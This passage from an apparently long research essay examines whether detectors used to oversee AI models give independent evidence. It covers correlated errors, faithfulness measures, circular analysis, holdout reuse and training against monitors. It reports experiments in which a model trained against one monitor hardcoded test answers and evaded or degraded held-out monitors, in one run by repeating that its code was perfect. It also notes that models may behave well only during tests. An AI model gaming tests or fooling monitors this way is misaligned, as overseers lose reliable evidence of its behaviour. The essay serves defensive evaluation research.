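|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Two, independent errors | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Two, correlation 0.1 | 81.9 | 17.1 | 83% |
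| Two, correlation 0.5 | 85.5 | 49.5 | 63% |

At a correlation of 0.5, a pass from the second detector after a pass from the first has a likelihood ratio of only 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, compared with 9 for the first pass. Almost all of this loss of evidence comes from bad models that pass both detectors. If the correlation applied only to bad models, the share of good models among those that pass both would still fall to 62 per cent.

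Measuring the correlation between two detectors' misses takes many bad models, which in practice means models with deliberately planted faults. *AuditBench* has 56. If each detector misses 10% of bad models, both would miss the same model about 0.6 times in 56 on average if their misses were independent, and about 3 times if the misses had a correlation of 0.5. A collection of this size is therefore only just large enough to distinguish the two cases, and the correlation might be different for models whose faults arose naturally.

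Two instruments can also stop being independent because someone trains them to agree. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* proposes a score for how well a model's written reasoning agrees with what interpretability tools detect inside it, and also tries to improve that agreement. Agreement is useful evidence before such training, because the text and the tools could easily have differed, but afterwards it may only show that the training worked.

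A model's behaviour is the obvious second source of evidence for any method that reads its internals. Redwood Research argues that internal evidence alone will rarely persuade people to do something costly, such as withdrawing a model. Few decision-makers will act just because a deception probe gives high scores whenever a model has a fake opportunity to escape. But they may act if the probe leads someone to an input on which the model does something that anyone can recognise as bad. Testers have to limit how hard they search for such inputs, because with enough optimisation they might be able to make any model look misaligned.

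Behavioural tests avoid errors in reading activations, but they miss other things. They can't reveal a goal the model hasn't acted on, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Some harmful acts may also be too subtle for people to recognise. Redwood's argument is mainly about what will convince people, rather than what is true.

### Changing the model to see if the explanation follows

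A tester can change a model's behaviour and check whether the explanation changes to match. This is especially useful when researchers have trained a model to explain itself, because a high score might only show that the model has memorised the explanations in its training data.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained language models to predict their own behaviour. In one task, Qwen3-8B receives a multiple-choice question with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and must predict how its answer would change without the hint. The researchers ran the original model with and without the hint to get the correct predictions, which they used as fixed training labels. They also added a KL penalty to keep the trained model's answers close to the original model's.

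Some answers changed anyway, which made some labels wrong. For example, the original model might have answered A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times. The label that removing the hint would change the answer is then wrong for the trained model. A model that had only learned to imitate its labels would still predict the change.

On new questions where the old label and the new behaviour disagreed, the model's prediction favoured its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time. The figure was 82 per cent in a task on judging who is at fault in a personal story, and 63 per cent in one on refusing requests. So the explanations had become connected to the model's new behaviour, even though no label described that behaviour.

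A second experiment makes it unlikely that the predictions were guesses. Guo and colleagues also trained a model to answer nonsense questions, without giving it explanations for them. It still correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint 90.5 per cent of the time. A model with the same explanation training that had never seen the nonsense questions predicted this model's behaviour only at chance.

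The connection doesn't always form. Without the KL penalty, the explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than the trained model's. In another version, the researchers rewrote the labels at every step so that a chosen share agreed with the model's current behaviour. The connection appeared when at least about 70 per cent agreed and collapsed at 60 per cent. Explanation training therefore seems to need labels that are mostly true of the current model, though they needn't come from it. Labels from a Llama model matched Qwen's on only 53 per cent of examples, but they also worked, though less accurately.

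The weight randomisation test for attribution maps is a cruder version of this design, since it checks only whether the map changes. Guo and colleagues' test is stricter because they can work out in advance what the new explanation should be.

Still, nothing in the researchers' experiment rewarded the model for a misleading explanation. The behaviour drifted as a side effect of training, and the labels were accurate when the researchers made them. If a developer rewarded explanations for sounding harmless, the model might learn to report some changes in its behaviour and not others. A tester would then have to change a behaviour that the reward discourages the model from reporting. The explanations also answer only one question about one hint, so they could all be correct and still omit most of what influenced the model's answer.

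### Optimising one measure and scoring another

When training has raised an explanation's score on one measure of faithfulness, a tester can use a different measure, as Friedrich and colleagues did with attribution maps.

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to written reasoning in three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Most of its "contextual" measures change the text by cutting the reasoning short, replacing it with filler, inserting a mistake or paraphrasing it. If the model uses its reasoning, paraphrasing should leave its original answer unchanged, while the other changes should make that answer less likely. The "parametric" measure instead alters the model, making it unlearn the knowledge behind one step of the reasoning, and checks whether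 the answer changes.

For each question, the researchers sampled several chains of thought and ranked them by one measure. They trained the model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer it to the worst one, then scored the trained model on the other measures too. Training on a contextual measure improved the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases, and training on the parametric measure improved contextual scores in 47 of 55.

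The contextual measures agreed less well with each other. Training on one of the four improved another in 96 of 144 cases, compared with about 72 expected if the measures were unrelated. Training on inserted mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. This may be because a model scores well on inserted mistakes by reacting to changes in its reasoning, and on paraphrasing by ignoring them. A developer who reported only the inserted-mistake score could therefore present a real loss as an improvement.

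The gains were also small. On one set of science questions, the most helpful contextual measure raised the parametric score by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on those questions rose in every training run too, which could explain some of the gains. If a model is more confident in its answer, its confidence can fall further when someone damages its reasoning, so several measures could rise together even if the reasoning doesn't describe the computation any better.

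The parametric measure isn't neutral either, because it partly reflects how much unlearning disturbs a model in general. In *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues made models unlearn irrelevant knowledge or text with shuffled words, and reasoning still received substantial faithfulness scores. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that no measure of faithfulness is a gold standard, and claim only to show how far the existing measures change together under training.

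When training optimises one score for faithful reasoning, a gain that fails to carry over to other measures is more informative than one that does. If only the optimised score rises, the training has probably exploited something peculiar to that score. If the other scores rise too, the reasoning may have become more faithful, or the measures may share a flaw.

### Using the same data twice

Neuroscientists have long had a similar problem. A brain scan contains around 100,000 small volumes, called voxels, and researchers often select the interesting ones before analysing them. If they use the same data for both steps, the chance patterns that made a voxel look interesting will also make the result look better. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call this double dipping in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*.

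One demonstration used brain scans of people who judged pictured objects either by whether they were animate or by whether they were pleasant. The researchers first used all the scans to choose voxels that responded differently in any two conditions. They then fitted a classifier to the odd-numbered scanning runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones, which looks like a proper separation. The classifier identified the type of judgement correctly more than 90 per cent of the time.

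The classifier did equally well after the researchers replaced the brain data with random numbers. By choosing voxels using all the data, a mistake known as double dipping, they had kept those whose noise happened to look alike in both halves of the data. When they chose voxels using independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, accuracy also fell to chance for the type of judgement, but only to about 75 per cent for the type of object, which was a real effect that double dipping had exaggerated.

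Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They don't think all 57 were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not have depended on the faulty step. In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (2023), Rubinov estimates that a broader kind of circularity, in which analyses present existing knowledge as new discovery, affected more than 3,000 studies in a decade.

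The same mistake is easy to make with probes, because a researcher can choose among dozens of layers. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, for example, reports the best AUROC over all layers on the held-out examples for newly fitted probes. With 250 examples of each class, this probably inflates the figures only slightly. The researchers could have avoided it by choosing the layer on one half of those examples and reporting the result on the other.

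### A holdout that survives repeated use

Fresh data restore independence for one test, but researchers usually reuse the same holdout, the data they kept back for testing. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who reuses a holdout. The training set and the holdout each had 10,000 examples with 10,000 features. The labels were random with even odds, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent. The analyst built a classifier from 500 features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, and its accuracy on the holdout was over 63 per cent.

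Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set. When the analyst asks how accurate a classifier is, the program compares its accuracy on the training and holdout sets. If the two figures are close, the program returns the training figure, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout set. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. In the simulation, the analyst no longer overestimated the classifier's accuracy.

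The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the budget for answers that reveal overfitting grows more slowly. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. The program's answers can also be slightly wrong by design, and in the simulation they could misstate accuracy by about four percentage points.

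A simpler result from Dwork and colleagues shows how quickly ordinary pass-or-fail answers can use up a holdout. If the holdout misleads an analyst with probability β on a question fixed in advance, then after *k* yes-or-no answers the probability is at most

2^*k* × β.

With 500 examples, the probability that measured accuracy is wrong by ten percentage points or more is at most 2 exp(−2 × 0.1² × 500), or about 0.009 per cent. This bound rises to 0.3 per cent after five answers and 9 per cent after ten. After fourteen it exceeds 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. Real analysts usually do much better than this worst case, but an optimiser that queries a detector at every training step is close to the kind of analyst the bound is meant to cover.

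These guarantees cover errors due to chance in sampling, not a probe's systematic errors. The reusable holdout protects the examples used to grade a detector, but developers still need another way to check whether the detector works.

### Training against one detector and testing the rest

Developers who train on some detectors and reserve others assume that the training doesn't make the reserved ones less effective. A commenter on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggested testing this directly by training a model against one of several methods for detecting planted misbehaviour. Researchers would then measure how much less often the model misbehaves, and how much worse the other methods have become at catching the misbehaviour that remains.

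*held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a post from Aether Research, describes a small experiment of this kind. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on programming tasks that it could pass by hardcoding the answer to a single test. A penalty from one of six detectors reduced the reward for passing, and the other five were held out. Four of the six were language models, either weak or strong, that rated how suspicious the output looked, with or without access to the chain of thought. The other two were linear probes.

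The researchers distinguish between evading a detector and degrading it. A model evades a detector if its cheating gets lower suspicion scores, but a new cutoff may still catch it. A model degrades a detector if the scores for cheating and for honest work move closer together. The researchers measured the separation between these scores with d′, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations.

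The held-out detectors were sometimes degraded, but more often they were evaded. Training against a probe weakened all four language-model monitors, and training against the weak monitors tended to weaken the probes. The strong monitors were very hard to evade, and training against them seemed to improve most of the other detectors. Most detectors also got slightly worse when the researchers trained against none of them, so the experiment needed that run as a control.

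In one run against a weak monitor, the model learned to repeat hundreds of times that its code was perfect. This fooled the weak monitor but made honest solutions look suspicious to the strong monitors. Although nobody had trained the model against the strong monitor that read the chain of thought, that monitor's AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810, and the probes became useless.

An AUROC of 0.81 corresponds to a fall in d′ from 3.75 to 1.25. Suppose both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and the developer sets the cutoff so that 90 per cent of honest solutions pass. The share of cheating solutions that also pass would then rise from about 0.7 per cent before training to about 51 per cent afterwards. The likelihood ratio of a pass, honest to cheating, would fall from about 130 to about 1.8.

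The experiment used one model and one set of tasks, and many of the estimates have wide error bars. It shows that a held-out detector can lose its value, but gives little idea of how often this would happen elsewhere. The probes also read activations from a frozen copy of the original model, and probes that read the trained model's own activations might have done worse.

It also didn't measure whether different detectors miss the same misbehaviour, which the calculation with two detectors depends on. Developers need to know both things, because training might cause two detectors that previously made independent errors to fail together. *Did you lie?* names training its deceptive models directly against lie detectors as an important next step, which would extend this kind of test to models whose lies researchers have verified.

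The held-out detectors in the Aether experiment got worse gradually, so a developer who checked them a few times during training could stop the run early. But the developer should limit the number of checks, because acting on them feeds information back into training, and should decide in advance what result would stop the run.

### What a study should disclose

Readers can judge whether evidence is independent only if they know how the researchers produced it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues couldn't tell whether the analysis was circular in 20 of the 134 papers they reviewed, because the published methods weren't detailed enough.

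A study of a trained model should list everything that influenced the training, including accidental influences. Penalties in the loss are the most obvious, but the list should also include detectors that filtered the data or helped someone choose between versions. Redwood Research warns that companies can easily put optimisation pressure on properties they meant to hold out and then be misled by their own evaluations. It credits Anthropic with reporting its errors openly. Publishing these details also lets outsiders find gaps, as Redwood Research did when it reviewed OpenAI's account.

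Researchers should report who or what made the labels for each detector, and whether the same person or model judged the final results. If one language model did both, a sample checked by people would help readers estimate the error shared by the labels and the judgments. Researchers who planted a fault should describe how they did it, and separate the results for models used to develop the tools from the results for other models.

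For each reserved test, researchers should report when they set it aside, how often they consulted it, whether they saw a score or only a pass or fail result each time, and what they changed as a result. A probe consulted once, after training, provides different evidence from one consulted every thousand steps while the developers abandoned three runs, even if both have the same AUROC on the final model.
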